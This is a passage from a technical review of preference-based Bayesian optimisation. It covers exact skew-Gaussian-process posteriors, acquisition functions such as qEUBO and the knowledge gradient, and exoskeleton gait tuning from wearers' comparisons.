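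The artist would then get the best shiny surface and the best matt one, with neither ranked above the other, but would still have to choose between them on the comparison screen. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) lists optimisation methods that learn from people, including the 2007 and 2017 ones, and finds that none allows for options the user cannot rank.

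## The exact posterior: skew Gaussian processes, 2020–2023

Most methods after 2017 kept Chu and Ghahramani's assumption of one utility function per user, and most also kept a normal approximation to the posterior, such as Laplace's. In *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020) proved that the true posterior belongs to the known family of unified skew-normal distributions, so a program can work with it directly.

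### A normal distribution cut by the answers

Set √2σ = 1 and suppose the user chooses v over u. Let D = f(v) − f(u) be the gap in utility, and let e be the standard normal noise in the comparison. The user chose v because the perceived margin, M = D + e, was positive.

Before the answer, M and all the utilities are jointly normal. From the answer we learn only that M isn't negative, so we get the posterior for the utilities by removing the part of the distribution where M is negative. The posterior is skewed because this removes most of the functions in which u is much better than v, but few of those in which v is better.

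With m comparisons there are m margins and m cuts. The posterior density is

p(f | answers) = N(f; 0, K) · Φ(f(v₁) − f(u₁)) ⋯ Φ(f(vₘ) − f(uₘ)) / P(all m margins are positive).

Benavoli and colleagues showed that the numerator, the product of prior and likelihood, is a unified skew-normal density, and that the utility of an option the user has never seen also has a distribution of this kind.

After a single comparison, the posterior mean has a simple formula, which takes three steps to derive. Let m(x) be the prior mean.

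1. If the program knew M, the mean of f(x) would be m(x) + Cov(f(x), D) / (Var D + 1) · (M − E[D]). This is the ordinary formula for a normal measurement, and the 1 is the variance of the noise.
2. The program knows only that M is positive. The average of M over its positive values is E[D] + √(Var D + 1) · φ(τ)/Φ(τ), where τ = E[D] / √(Var D + 1).
3. Putting this average in place of M gives

E[f(x) | v chosen] = m(x) + φ(τ)/Φ(τ) · Cov(f(x), D) / √(Var D + 1).

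The factor φ(τ)/Φ(τ) measures how surprising the answer was. It is 0.29 when the model gave the choice a high probability (τ = 1), 0.80 when it gave both options equal probability (τ = 0) and 1.53 when it gave the choice a low probability (τ = −1). A surprising choice therefore moves the estimates about five times as far as an expected one. Wu and Gardner's exact knowledge gradient, an acquisition function, relies on this formula.

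The formula no longer works after the second comparison, because the distribution isn't normal by then. The program would have to compute the average of several correlated margins that must all be positive, and that average has no simple formula in general.

### The error in a normal approximation

For two items with independent N(0, 1) utilities, Var D is 2 and τ is 0. The utilities have covariances of 1 and −1 with D, so their exact posterior means are ±0.80/√3 = ±0.46. If the user sees the same pair again, the two margins have a correlation of 2/3, and the probability of the same choice is 1/2 + arcsin(2/3)/π = 0.73. For the same example, the Laplace approximation gave means of ±0.38 and a probability of 0.70.

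These errors are small, but they grow quickly as the user becomes more reliable. The table repeats the calculation with a tenth of the noise and includes expectation propagation, the alternative that Chu and Ghahramani tried on ordered grades. Expectation propagation adjusts a normal distribution until its mean and variance match those of the posterior, and the match is exact when there is only one answer.

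| Noise (√2σ) | Method | Winner's mean utility | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of the same choice again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact | 0.46 | 1.07 | 73% |
| 1 | Laplace | 0.38 | 1.03 | 70% |
| 1 | Expectation propagation | 0.46 | 1.07 | 74% |
| 0.1 | Exact | 0.56 | 0.86 | 97% |
| 0.1 | Laplace | 0.13 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 0.1 | Expectation propagation | 0.56 | 0.86 | 90% |

When there is little noise, almost any positive gap between the utilities of the chosen and rejected items explains the user's answer equally well. The prior favours small gaps, so the posterior peaks just above zero, although most of its probability lies much further out. The Laplace approximation is centred on that peak, so it captures hardly any of the information in an almost infallible user's answer. Expectation propagation has the right mean and variance, but its symmetric curve gives the rejected item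 a 9% chance of being the better one, compared with the true figure of 2%.

### Drawing samples

To use the exact posterior after many comparisons, a program draws random samples from it. In Benavoli and colleagues' method, the program first draws a set of positive margins, then draws the utilities from the normal distribution that those margins imply. The margins don't depend on which new option is being considered, so the program can draw them once and reuse them for every candidate.

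Drawing the margins is the hard part. Benavoli and colleagues used linear elliptical slice sampling, which moves from one valid set of margins to another and never rejects a draw. Simple rejection sampling would draw from the uncut distribution and discard every set that contained a negative margin. With 20 unrelated comparisons, it would keep about one set in a million.

The posterior is exact only for a given kernel, whose parameters must still be estimated from the data. The evidence for them is the probability that all m margins are positive, which takes a lot of computation when m is large. Benavoli and colleagues therefore split the answers into groups of 30, add up the groups' probabilities and subtract one less than the number of groups. This gives a lower bound on the evidence, but with a prior mean of zero no group can have a probability above 1/2, so with two or more groups the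 bound is never above zero. Maximising it still favours parameters that fit some groups well, but the result can be far from the true maximum.

### Tests against the Laplace approximation

Benavoli and colleagues put this posterior into a search that compares each new option x with a reference option r, the winner so far. They tried three acquisition functions:

- **Upper credible bound** takes the upper end of the 95% interval for f(x) − f(r).
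- **Thompson sampling** draws one function from the posterior and picks the x with the largest lead over r.
- **EIIG** combines the probability that x beats r with the information that the comparison should provide.

Using the difference f(x) − f(r) helps avoid the near-duplicate questions that expected improvement (EI) can produce. If x is almost identical to r, the difference is almost certainly close to zero, so its upper bound is low.

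The formula printed for EIIG subtracts the information gain, which would penalise informative questions. Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama (2023), in *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*, treated this as a probable typo and added it instead.

The cleanest test compared the exact posterior with the Laplace approximation on a function of one variable, using the same kernel parameters for both so that only the posterior differed. In one run, the two methods led to almost the same first point. The second point was very close to the maximum with the exact posterior, but at the edge of the search space with the Laplace approximation. Over 20 runs, each starting with 10 random comparisons, the exact posterior did better with all three acquisition functions, though by less with Thompson sampling.

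The simulated user in this test made no errors, a condition under which the Laplace approximation should do worst. Benavoli and colleagues also report a variance parameter of 0.02, which is the kernel variance in their notation. But if the kernel variance were 0.02 and the noise variance were 1, the posterior would be almost perfectly normal, and they measured strong skewness. The 0.02 is therefore probably the noise variance, which would make the test's conditions close to those in the low-noise half of the table.

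They then ran 100 comparisons on each of six standard functions with one to six inputs, repeating each run 20 times. The exact posterior gave the best results on every function with every acquisition function. In these runs, each method was used to select its own kernel parameters, so the posterior may not explain the whole difference.

Surprisingly, the exact method was also faster. But Benavoli and colleagues computed the acquisition functions from 2,000 random samples for both methods, even though some of these functions have closed-form formulas under the Laplace approximation. They did this so that sampling randomness would not favour either method. This makes the comparison of search results fairer, but it removes the main reason for using the Laplace approximation, its speed.

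### How well do the approximations predict choices?

*A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) extended the exact posterior to data that mix choices with other observations, and compared it with expectation propagation. Takeno and colleagues objected to the data used in that comparison, in which every option in one interval lost and every option in another won. Such data make the posterior far more skewed than a normal session would.

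They ran their own test with 50 random comparisons, treating 10,000 samples from the exact posterior as the truth. On the Ackley function with four inputs, the Laplace approximation underestimated the mean utilities and the choice probabilities. Expectation propagation estimated the means very accurately but often got the choice probabilities wrong, especially those near 0 or 1. It also ranked the pairs differently, so a rule that selects questions by choice probability could pick a different one. The same pattern appeared on functions with two and six inputs.

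Benavoli and colleagues concluded that any symmetrical approximation would predict poorly. The results of Takeno and colleagues support the narrower claim that a symmetrical approximation can be good enough for finding the option with the highest mean but is less reliable for predicting which option wins a comparison. The noise variance was only 0.0001, so these results also apply to a user who almost never makes a mistake.

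Takeno and colleagues sped up the sampling by replacing slice sampling with Gibbs sampling, which redraws one margin at a time from a normal distribution conditioned on all the others and cut off at zero. In their tests, Gibbs sampling took about 0.55 seconds, compared with 1.6 to 1.7 seconds for slice sampling, and its successive samples were less correlated.

They also stopped sampling the utilities. Once the margins are known, a formula gives the mean utilities, so the program only needs to average its results over the sampled margins. In the two-item example with √2σ = 1, this cuts the variance of each sample's estimate of the winner's mean from 0.79 to 0.12, so the program needs six to seven times fewer samples for the same accuracy.

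### The hallucination believer

Even with these improvements, averaging over a thousand samples for every candidate is slow. Takeno and colleagues proposed a shortcut, the hallucination believer, that needs only one sample per question:

1. Take the winner of the last comparison as the first option.
2. Draw one set of margins that agrees with all the user's answers so far. This is the "hallucination".
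3. Treat the drawn margins as if the user had reported them as numbers, so that the posterior becomes an ordinary Gaussian process.
4. Choose the second option with an ordinary acquisition function, such as EI or the upper confidence bound.

For two items with √2σ = 1, a drawn margin of 1 gives an expected gap of 0.67, and a drawn margin of 3 gives an expected gap of 2. Averaging over all possible draws gives the exact expected gap, 0.92. No single question uses the full posterior, but over a session the draws reflect its skewness.

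The randomness also affects which position the program tries next. In the earlier example, the user preferred slider position 0.3 to position 0.8, with a lengthscale of 0.2 and √2σ = 1. If the program draws a margin of 3, EI peaks at about 0.28, right beside the incumbent, as it did under the Laplace approximation. If it draws a margin of 0.3, EI is highest near 0.01 and 0.49. The program can therefore still propose a nearly useless comparison, but it is less likely to do so repeatedly.

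Thompson sampling goes further and draws the whole utility function at random. Takeno and colleagues argue that this adds too much randomness when there are many parameters, because a random function can have a high peak in any unexplored region.

### Results on 12 functions

Takeno and colleagues compared the hallucination believer with seven other methods on 12 standard functions with two to six inputs, running each method from 10 random starting points. They measured regret against the number of comparisons and computing time.

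EI with the Laplace approximation did worst. EI with expectation propagation did better, but often stopped improving because it repeatedly selected similar options. Duelling Thompson sampling, the 2017 rule, did poorly on problems with four and six inputs. It was run with expectation propagation on a model of single options, so this wasn't a test of the original pair model.

The upper credible bound and EIIG, both computed from many exact samples, often improved quickly per comparison but slowly per second. Thompson sampling from the exact posterior was fast and worked well on functions with few inputs, but converged slowly on those with four and six inputs. The hallucination believer matched the best methods per comparison and improved faster per second than the methods that rely on many samples.

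The comparison between the two versions of EI is the best evidence here that the approximation matters, since both used the same rule and chose the incumbent in the same way. The hallucination believer's lead is harder to interpret because it differs from EI with expectation propagation in its posterior, random draws and choice of incumbent. In a further test, maximising the mean after each random draw worked about as well as EI on all but one of the functions tried, so much of the benefit may come from the randomness. Takeno and colleagues didn't test drawing the margins from a normal approximation, which would have separated the effect of the randomness from that of the posterior.

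This method and that of Benavoli and colleagues both replace the incumbent whenever it loses a comparison. This works when the simulated user almost never makes a mistake, but with a real user, one careless click would replace a good option with a bad one. Takeno and colleagues calculate regret on the assumption that the program recommends whichever option won last.

### When an exact posterior is worth the wait

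In 2007, Brochu and colleagues expected the choice of approximation to matter little compared with the uncertainty in users' judgments. They were about right for a user as noisy as the one in the first half of the table, since predictions of 70% and 73% are practically the same, but wrong for a reliable user, such as the simulated user in their own experiments, who never made an error. Their material gallery still worked well, so a search can be useful even with a poor approximation.

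The exact posterior should therefore help most when the user is consistent and has answered few questions, which is also when each answer is most informative. An artist may be close to this case when comparing two obviously different surfaces, but probably not when comparing two similar shades.

How much the computation time matters depends on how long the user already has to wait. The banner designers took 4.2 seconds per choice, so half a second to draw the margins would hardly bother them. Averaging over many samples while searching for the best candidate takes longer, but this wouldn't matter if rendering the next image took a minute.

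The approximation also accounts for only part of the delay. In *Adaptive KappaSharp*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that 50 comparisons with the Laplace approximation took roughly two minutes on most of their standard test functions, or two to three seconds per comparison.

Shao and colleagues also ran EI with expectation propagation and with Gibbs sampling. Their baseline used the Laplace approximation with a different acquisition function, the expected utility of the better option in the pair. The table gives the change in final utility relative to that baseline, averaged over 60 runs.

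| Problem | Parameters | EI, expectation propagation | EI, Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2 | 16 | −75.2% | +9.6% |
| Ackley | 8 | −130.2% | −52.5% |
| Plasma treatment | 16 | −73.1% | −40.3% |
| Levy | 10 | −82.9% | −22.0% |

The Laplace baseline did significantly better in every case except Gibbs sampling on DTLZ2, where the difference could be due to chance. This comparison doesn't show that Laplace is the better approximation, because the acquisition functions also differed, and Shao and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to EI. Of the two EI versions, the one using Gibbs sampling did better on all four problems. A more accurate posterior seems to help when the acquisition function stays the same, but a good acquisition function can matter more.

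Computing the posterior exactly also can't add information missing from the answers. When no chain of comparisons links two groups of options, only the prior relates their utilities, and Shao and colleagues prove that this holds for any method of fitting the model. The problem is worse when every question introduces two new options, because each answer then adds two unknown utilities but only one constraint. Methods that include the previous winner in the next question mostly avoid this problem.

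Their own remedy keeps the Laplace approximation and adds a penalty that pulls the fitted utilities towards zero, more strongly where the prior is weak. A version that applies the penalty only when the model is confident about recent comparisons significantly improved the search on 5 of 11 problems and significantly worsened it on none. In the two-item example, the exact means are further from zero than the Laplace peak, so this penalty would move the estimates away from the exact means. The search can therefore improve even when the estimated utilities become less accurate.

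## Choosing the most valuable comparison: qEUBO and the knowledge gradient, 2022–2026

Expected improvement (EI) was designed for programs that measure utility directly. When the user only makes choices, an answer is useful because it can change which option the program recommends. In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) built an acquisition function on this idea, and it is simpler than many earlier ones.

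### The value of a question

Suppose the program can ask one more question and must then recommend the option with the highest posterior mean. Before it asks the user to compare x with y, it can work out how good that recommendation will be on average:

V(x, y) = P(x chosen) · max E[f(z) | x chosen] + P(y chosen) · max E[f(z) | y chosen],

where each maximum runs over all options z, including those not in the question. Subtracting the highest posterior mean before the question gives the knowledge gradient, which is the expected gain from asking. The subtracted term is the same for every question, so V and the knowledge gradient select the same pair.

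If the program would recommend the same option after either answer, the gain is exactly zero. The 2017 rule based on Copeland scores lacks this property.

A program that always asks the question with the highest V is called one-step optimal. Its choice is the best one if only one question remains. In a session of 50 questions, it could do worse than a program that plans ahead, because some questions are useful mainly for the later ones they make possible.

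Maximising V also takes a lot of computation, because for every candidate pair the program has to find the posterior after each possible answer and then search for the maximum of each new posterior mean.

### The expected utility of the best option

Astudillo and colleagues replace V with the expected utility of the best option shown:

qEUBO(x₁, …, x_q) = E[max{f(x₁), …, f(x_q)}],

where q is the number of options in the question. The version for two options, EUBO, comes from Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, who used it for comparisons between measured outcomes. If the posterior is normal, it has a closed form:

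EUBO(x, y) = μ(y) + ΔΦ(Δ/s) + sφ(Δ/s),

where Δ = μ(x) − μ(y) and s is the standard deviation of f(x) − f(y). The last two terms are the average amount by which x beats y, counting zero when it loses. They look like the EI formula, but s takes into account that y's utility is also uncertain and that the two utilities may be correlated.

Suppose the utilities are independent and the program is choosing between two questions. The first compares two options that both have mean 1, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, so EUBO is 1 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 1.08. The second compares an incumbent of mean 1 with an option of mean 0.5, and their difference has a standard deviation of 1.2, so EUBO is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.66 + 1.2 × 0.37 = 1.27. The program should therefore ask the second question and test the uncertain option, although its mean is lower.

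EUBO also avoids the near-duplicate question in the earlier one-slider example. There, the user had preferred position 0.3 to 0.8, and EI led the program to compare 0.28 with 0.3. Under the same Laplace approximation, that pair has an EUBO of only 0.41. The pair with the highest EUBO, 0.73, is roughly 0 and 0.37. Neither position is the incumbent, because EUBO can choose both options freely.

If the user never makes a mistake, the pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest V. The proof has two steps:

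1. After the answer, the program could always recommend the option the user chose, which is the better of the two. The best recommendation is at least as good as that, so V(x, y) is at least EUBO(x, y).
2. Take any pair (x, y), and let a and b be the options the program would recommend after each of the two answers. The better of a and b is at least as good as whichever one the program ends up recommending. So EUBO(a, b) is at least V(x, y).

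The V of the pair with the highest EUBO reaches that EUBO (first step), and no question can have a higher V (second step). The argument works for any number of options and doesn't require a Gaussian process.

Adding a constant to every utility adds the same constant to every question's EUBO, so the ranking of questions stays the same. In the banner-design tool, it could change the ranking, because the tool multiplied EUBO by a probability.

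No such simple formula exists for more than two options. Instead, the program draws random utilities for all q options from the posterior, takes the maximum in each draw and averages these maxima. BoTorch, an open-source library for Bayesian optimisation, includes both versions. Its two-option version also lets the programmer fix the previous winner as one of the options.

### What noise costs

EUBO scores a question without accounting for the mistakes that real users make. Astudillo and colleagues bound the resulting loss for a user who chooses x over y with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(x) − f(y))/λ)), where a larger λ means more mistakes.

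For pairs, the bound is about 0.28λ. If the gap between the two options is t times λ, the user picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + eᵗ), so a program that recommends the user's choice loses λt/(1 + eᵗ) on average. This loss is small when the options are nearly equal, because a mistake matters little, and when they are far apart, because mistakes are rare. It peaks at 0.28λ when t = 1.28, where the user errs 22% of the time. The bound is 0.60λ for four options and 0.81λ for six.

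The bound compares the selected question with the best question for a user who makes no mistakes, which is worth at least as much as the best question for a noisy user. How much it guarantees depends on the possible gain. If the best question has a V of 1.27 and the current recommendation is worth 1, the possible gain is 0.27. With λ = 0.1, the bound guarantees at least 0.24 of that gain. With λ = 1, it allows a loss of 0.28, so it guarantees no gain.

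### How batch expected improvement gets stuck

Most of the comparisons in Astudillo and colleagues' paper are with batch EI. Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues (2020), in *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization*, adapted this rule from problems in which a program measures several points at once. It scores a set of options by

E[max(0, max{f(x₁), …, f(x_q)} − μmax)],

where μmax is the posterior mean of the incumbent. Unlike the 2007 method, batch EI does not have to include the incumbent in the question.

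Early in a session, the best option in a new set usually beats a weak incumbent, so the outer maximum hardly matters and batch EI selects nearly the same questions as qEUBO. The two rules choose differently once the program has a good incumbent whose utility it knows well. Batch EI leaves that incumbent out of the next question because measuring it again would bring no improvement. But a choice gives only relative information, so the program can't find out whether a new option beats the incumbent without some comparison that connects them.

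Astudillo and colleagues built an example in which this goes on forever. The following version gives two new options, C and D, a 30% probability of being good. They are either both good, with utilities of 1 and 0.5, or both bad, with utilities of −0.5 and −1. In both cases, C and D are equally likely to be the better option. The incumbent has a known utility of 0. A fourth option has a known utility of −1 and does not affect the result.

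Batch EI is 0.300 for comparing C with D and 0.225 for comparing C with the incumbent, so the program presents C and D to the user. The answer shows which of them is better but not whether they are good or bad, so the program still recommends the incumbent. Astudillo and colleagues prove that if the user makes occasional mistakes, batch EI selects the same comparison every time. The expected regret stays at 0.3 however many answers the user gives.

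EUBO is −0.050 for C against D and 0.225 for C against the incumbent, so it selects the second comparison, which is the useful one. Unlike batch EI, which counts the bad case as zero, EUBO counts the low utility that the user would get from C or D.

For qEUBO with pairs, Astudillo and colleagues prove that the expected simple regret falls faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions. In their proof, every question reduces the expected uncertainty about the ranking of the options by at least a fixed multiple of the probability that the current favourite is not the best. The total uncertainty is finite, so these probabilities have a finite sum, and so do the expected regrets. Further answers can't raise the expected regret, so it must fall faster than 1/n.

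The proof assumes a finite set of options with no ties, and a user whose probability of picking the better option in any pair exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin. It also assumes that the expected lead of one option over another is roughly proportional to its chance of being better. Astudillo and colleagues show that this holds when utility gaps have fixed upper and lower limits, or when the user is right equally often whatever the gap. The usual model, a Gaussian process with probit or logistic noise, fits neither case because it allows gaps of any size. The result still separates qEUBO from batch EI, since the example with C and D satisfies all the assumptions.

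### Information instead of utility

V scores a question by the utility of the final recommendation. Another approach is to measure how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. The entropy criterion of Houlsby and colleagues, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), measures this reduction for the whole of f.

When √2σ = 1 and the posterior is normal, BALD also has a simple approximate formula. Let Δ and s be the mean and standard deviation of f(x) − f(y), as before, and let h(p) be the entropy in bits of an answer with probability p. The expected information is

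h(Φ(Δ/√(s² + 1))) − C · exp(−Δ²/(2(s² + C²))) / √(s² + C²),

with C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. Only the difference in utility appears in the formula, so BALD can't distinguish a comparison of two excellent options from a comparison of two terrible ones. The incumbent of mean 1 against the option of mean 0.5 should yield 0.33 bits. Two options of mean −3, whose difference has a standard deviation of 1.5, should yield 0.43 bits, so BALD selects them. The answer would almost certainly leave the recommendation unchanged.

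Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other methods on three artificial and eight standard classification data sets, and on three preference data sets that, like Chu and Ghahramani's, came from numerical targets. BALD was consistently among the best at predicting unseen answers, the task it was designed for. A decision-theoretic method came closest on the classification problems, but it took much longer and needed the test cases in advance.

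The same work gives another reason to be careful with the Laplace approximation. On a medical data set, questions selected with it yielded about 40% less information than the best available question, compared with 7.5% less for questions selected with expectation propagation.

*Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization* narrows the target from the whole of f to the position of its maximum. Its acquisition function, multinomial predictive entropy search, estimates the information in three stages:

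1. The program draws 1,000 random utility functions from the posterior and evaluates them at the options in the question and at 20 candidates for the best option.
2. It sorts the draws into groups according to which candidate has the highest utility.
3. It calculates the user's choice probabilities within each group and compares them with the average over all draws.

A question is informative if the choice probabilities differ strongly between groups, because the answer then helps to show which candidate is the best.

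The example with C and D distinguishes the four criteria. The two amounts of information in the table are calculated for a user who makes no mistakes.

| Comparison | Batch EI | EUBO | Bits about f | Bits about the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C with D | 0.300 | −0.050 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| C with the incumbent | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

BALD starts with the same unhelpful question as batch EI. Once the order of C and D is known, asking again yields no information, so BALD moves on to a question about the incumbent. Entropy search, like EUBO, selects the useful question immediately.

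Information about the best option differs from utility. If two surfaces are almost equally good, learning which is best can provide a full bit of information but gain the artist almost nothing. EUBO gives such a question a low score because it weights each possible mistake by how much utility it would lose.

In *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization*, entropy search had lower regret than EI and duelling Thompson sampling on five problems with one to six inputs. It kept this lead even when its simulated user could declare a tie, while the other two methods got more information because their users always had to state a preference. Each result is an average of only 10 runs, and the paper predates EUBO.

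### Tests on six problems

Astudillo and colleagues compared qEUBO with entropy search, batch EI, a version of batch EI that allows for uncertainty about the incumbent, batch Thompson sampling and random questions. All the methods used the same kind of Gaussian process on single options, so the test isolates the effect of the acquisition function, unlike the 2017 experiments.

Three of the six problems are the standard test functions Ackley, Alpine1 and Hartmann. The other three use real data: the design of a car cab, the choice among 100 kinds of sushi, and an animation of fire. For the animation, people compared 100 random pairs and said which looked more like fire. The researchers fitted a model to these answers and used it as the true utility function. A simulated user with logistic noise answered all the questions.

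Each run began with four random questions per parameter, followed by 150 questions chosen by the method. The researchers averaged the results over 50 or 100 runs. With two options per question, qEUBO had the lowest regret on every problem except the car cab. Batch EI was generally second, followed by Thompson sampling. Batch EI did about as well as qEUBO at first but then tended to stop improving, as the theory suggests.

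Another test on Alpine1 reproduced the conditions of the example with C and D more directly. The initial data included many comparisons between one good setting and random others, so the program could estimate that setting's utility precisely. Batch EI made little progress, while qEUBO improved steadily. This situation is common in practice, for example when an artist starts from a look that already works and wants something better.

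The researchers also varied the noise on three of the problems, setting it so that the user chose wrongly 10%, 20% or 30% of the time when comparing random pairs from the best 1% of options. qEUBO stayed ahead at all three levels, but its lead was largest when the noise was lowest. This fits the bound, which is tighter when λ is small.

The table gives the average time in seconds that each method needed to select a question.

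| Problem | Parameters | Batch EI | Thompson sampling | qEUBO | Entropy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 6 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 12.4 | 24.8 |
| Alpine1 | 7 | 8.9 | 6.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| Hartmann | 6 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 15.3 |
| Animation | 5 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 13.5 |
| Car cab | 7 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 12.7 |
| Sushi | 4 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 23.9 |

Astudillo and colleagues consider qEUBO fast enough for interactive use, but a user who takes 4.2 seconds to choose, as the banner designers did, would spend most of the session waiting. Astudillo's team suggests that the program prepare a follow-up question for each possible answer while the user is deciding. With two options, this doubles the computation but could remove much of the wait.

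The results are good evidence that qEUBO selects better questions than batch EI when the user behaves as the model assumes. They are weaker evidence about entropy search in general, because that method has to approximate a difficult integral. Astudillo and colleagues point out that a poor approximation can hurt its performance, so its weak results may be partly due to the approximation rather than the method's aim. The comparison also left out methods based on the exact posterior, such as the hallucination believer.

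### Two options or four

With four options per question, qEUBO had the lowest regret on all six problems and reached a given level of regret in fewer questions than with two. Going from four to six options helped less, and less consistently. Astudillo and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Siivola and colleagues, who saw no clear difference between batch sizes from two to six.

The two findings are compatible because Astudillo and colleagues plotted regret against the number of questions, while Siivola and colleagues plotted the best value found against the number of options shown. After seeing 40 options, a user has answered 20 questions about pairs or 10 about sets of four. If one answer about four options is as useful as two answers about pairs, Siivola and colleagues' curves for pairs and sets of four should coincide, while Astudillo and colleagues' curves should show lower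 regret for sets of four.

This is roughly what one would expect, since a pick from four can provide at most 2 bits and a pick from two at most 1. The initial random questions in the larger version also had four options each, so on a problem with seven parameters they covered 112 options in total instead of 56.

As with the design galleries, larger sets help less when each option is expensive to produce. Siivola and colleagues give the example of food design, where a company can make only a small batch of products at a time and has to test them while they are fresh.

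Having users rank all four options instead of picking a winner improved the search only slightly, by less than the difference between acquisition functions, so the extra effort hardly seems justified.

In Siivola and colleagues' experiments on real preferences for sushi and candy, every method barely beat random search, because the available features explained too little of what people liked. A better acquisition function can't help much if similar settings don't have similar utilities. Siivola and colleagues suggest that random questions with large sets may be a good option when the data are very noisy.

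### The exact knowledge gradient

In 2026, Wu and Gardner showed that V is tractable for noisy comparisons. Researchers had thought otherwise, which was partly why EUBO became popular. A comparison has only two possible answers, and the posterior mean after either one has the closed form given earlier, so the program can calculate every term of V directly. The calculation is exact for the next answer, but it starts from a normal approximation to the posterior given the previous answers.

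Computing V still requires finding two maxima. Wu and Gardner avoid a nested search by optimising four points together: the two options in the question and the one option the program would recommend after each possible answer. The program then discards the recommendations and asks the question. With six sliders, this means searching over 24 numbers instead of the 12 that EUBO needs.

The next table shows how noise changes the value of a question, assuming independent utilities, probit noise with √2σ = 1, and no other options worth recommending. Under the last assumption, EUBO equals what V would be if the user made no mistakes.

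| Means | Standard deviation of the difference | EUBO | V with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.27 | 1.16 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.5 | 1.23 | 1.14 |

Noise removes about four fifths of the gain from comparing the two nearly equal options in the top row, but only about two fifths of the gain in the second row. It also reverses the ranking of the bottom two rows. EUBO slightly favours two options of equal mean, while the exact calculation favours the more uncertain option, because the user is more likely to notice a large difference.

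The table also contradicts Wu and Gardner's remark that EUBO is a lower bound on the exact value when answers are noisy. EUBO is a lower bound only when answers are noise-free. If the user clicked at random, no question would have any value, but every EUBO score would stay the same.

Wu and Gardner tested the exact rule against EUBO, random questions and LogEI on six functions with two to seven parameters. LogEI uses the logarithm of EI, which makes the maximum easier to find where EI is close to zero. They used the batch form of LogEI without adapting it to comparisons. Each run had four initial questions per parameter, then 100 chosen by the method being tested, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They set the noise as Astudillo and colleagues did, with error rates of 10% and 30% among the best 1% of options.

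At the lower error rate, the exact knowledge gradient beat all the other methods on five of the six functions. At the higher rate, it beat nearly all the other methods. These results support the exact rule, but the experiments used fewer runs than those of Astudillo and colleagues and tested only artificial functions.

LogEI was surprisingly competitive with both EUBO and the exact knowledge gradient, even though it is a form of batch EI, which can fail indefinitely. One possible explanation is that the runs began with scattered questions, so the estimate of the incumbent's utility was never precise enough to trigger that failure. Another is that batch EI's earlier weakness came partly from the difficulty of maximising it. Wu and Gardner didn't run ordinary batch EI, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Batch EI can still provably fail, but the failure may be uncommon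 in sessions of 100 questions that start from scratch.

In a case study on the two-parameter Levy function, EUBO did slightly better than the exact knowledge gradient. After 50 questions to a user who made no mistakes, the regret was 0.0182 with EUBO and 0.0191 with the knowledge gradient. A gap this small in a single example doesn't show that either rule is better. EUBO selected pairs very close together near the estimated maximum, whereas the knowledge gradient placed the two options further apart, on either side of it, to learn which way the utility sloped.

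Wu and Gardner attribute the result to the noise setting. Their rule's lookahead calculation used √2σ = 1, so the rule avoided close comparisons that this user would have answered correctly. An exact calculation can therefore select worse questions than EUBO if the assumed noise is wrong, and a short session with a real user provides little data for estimating the noise.

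## Tuning an exoskeleton to its wearer, and the limits of human judges

In the tests of qEUBO and the exact knowledge gradient, simulated users answered the questions, and their mistakes always followed the model's assumptions. Between 2019 and 2021, a group based mainly at the California Institute of Technology tried preference learning on people walking in Atalante, a motorised lower-body exoskeleton that the company Wandercraft developed for people with paralysis. Like the graphics artist, its wearers can tell whether a gait is comfortable, but not which step length or pelvis angle would improve it. The researchers also measured the wearers' energy use, but could learn nothing about their preferences from it, because the exoskeleton does the walking.

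### One walk against the last

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoSpar, which uses Chu and Ghahramani's model with the probit likelihood and picks each new gait by Thompson sampling. The wearer walks until they have an opinion, then says whether the gait was better or worse than the previous one.

Wearers had difficulty remembering more than two trials, so CoSpar compares each gait only with the one before it. This also saves walking, since 150 trials yield 149 answers instead of the 75 they would yield if every question required two new gaits. In simulations of that length, the version with two new gaits per question learned most slowly. Consecutive comparisons also link all the gaits in a single chain, avoiding the disconnected groups that Shao and colleagues warned about.

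Three able-bodied subjects tested step lengths between 8 and 18 cm in 20 trials each. Each subject then walked with the step lengths that the model rated best, average and worst, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three subjects ranked them as the model predicted, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. One subject repeated the procedure with two parameters at a time, and the rankings matched again. Twenty trials therefore seem to be enough to tell good step lengths from bad ones. The test is a weak check of the model's precision, because the best and worst settings on its curve should be easy to tell apart.

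### Suggestions as extra comparisons

After each trial, the wearer could also ask for a different step length, which is called coactive feedback. A request for a longer or shorter step meant a change of 20% of the range, and a request for a slightly longer or shorter one meant 10%. If a wearer who has just walked with 12 cm steps asks for longer ones, the program adds "14 cm beats 12 cm" to the data, as though the wearer had tried both. It can give such comparisons less weight than comparisons between steps the wearer has tried.

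A suggestion also changes the estimated utility of other gaits. With the experiment's lengthscale of 3 cm, this one request raises the estimate for a 16 cm step about twice as much as for the requested 14 cm step. The two compared settings are strongly correlated, so the model mainly learns the direction in which utility increases. A wearer who wanted exactly 14 cm would have to correct the program later.

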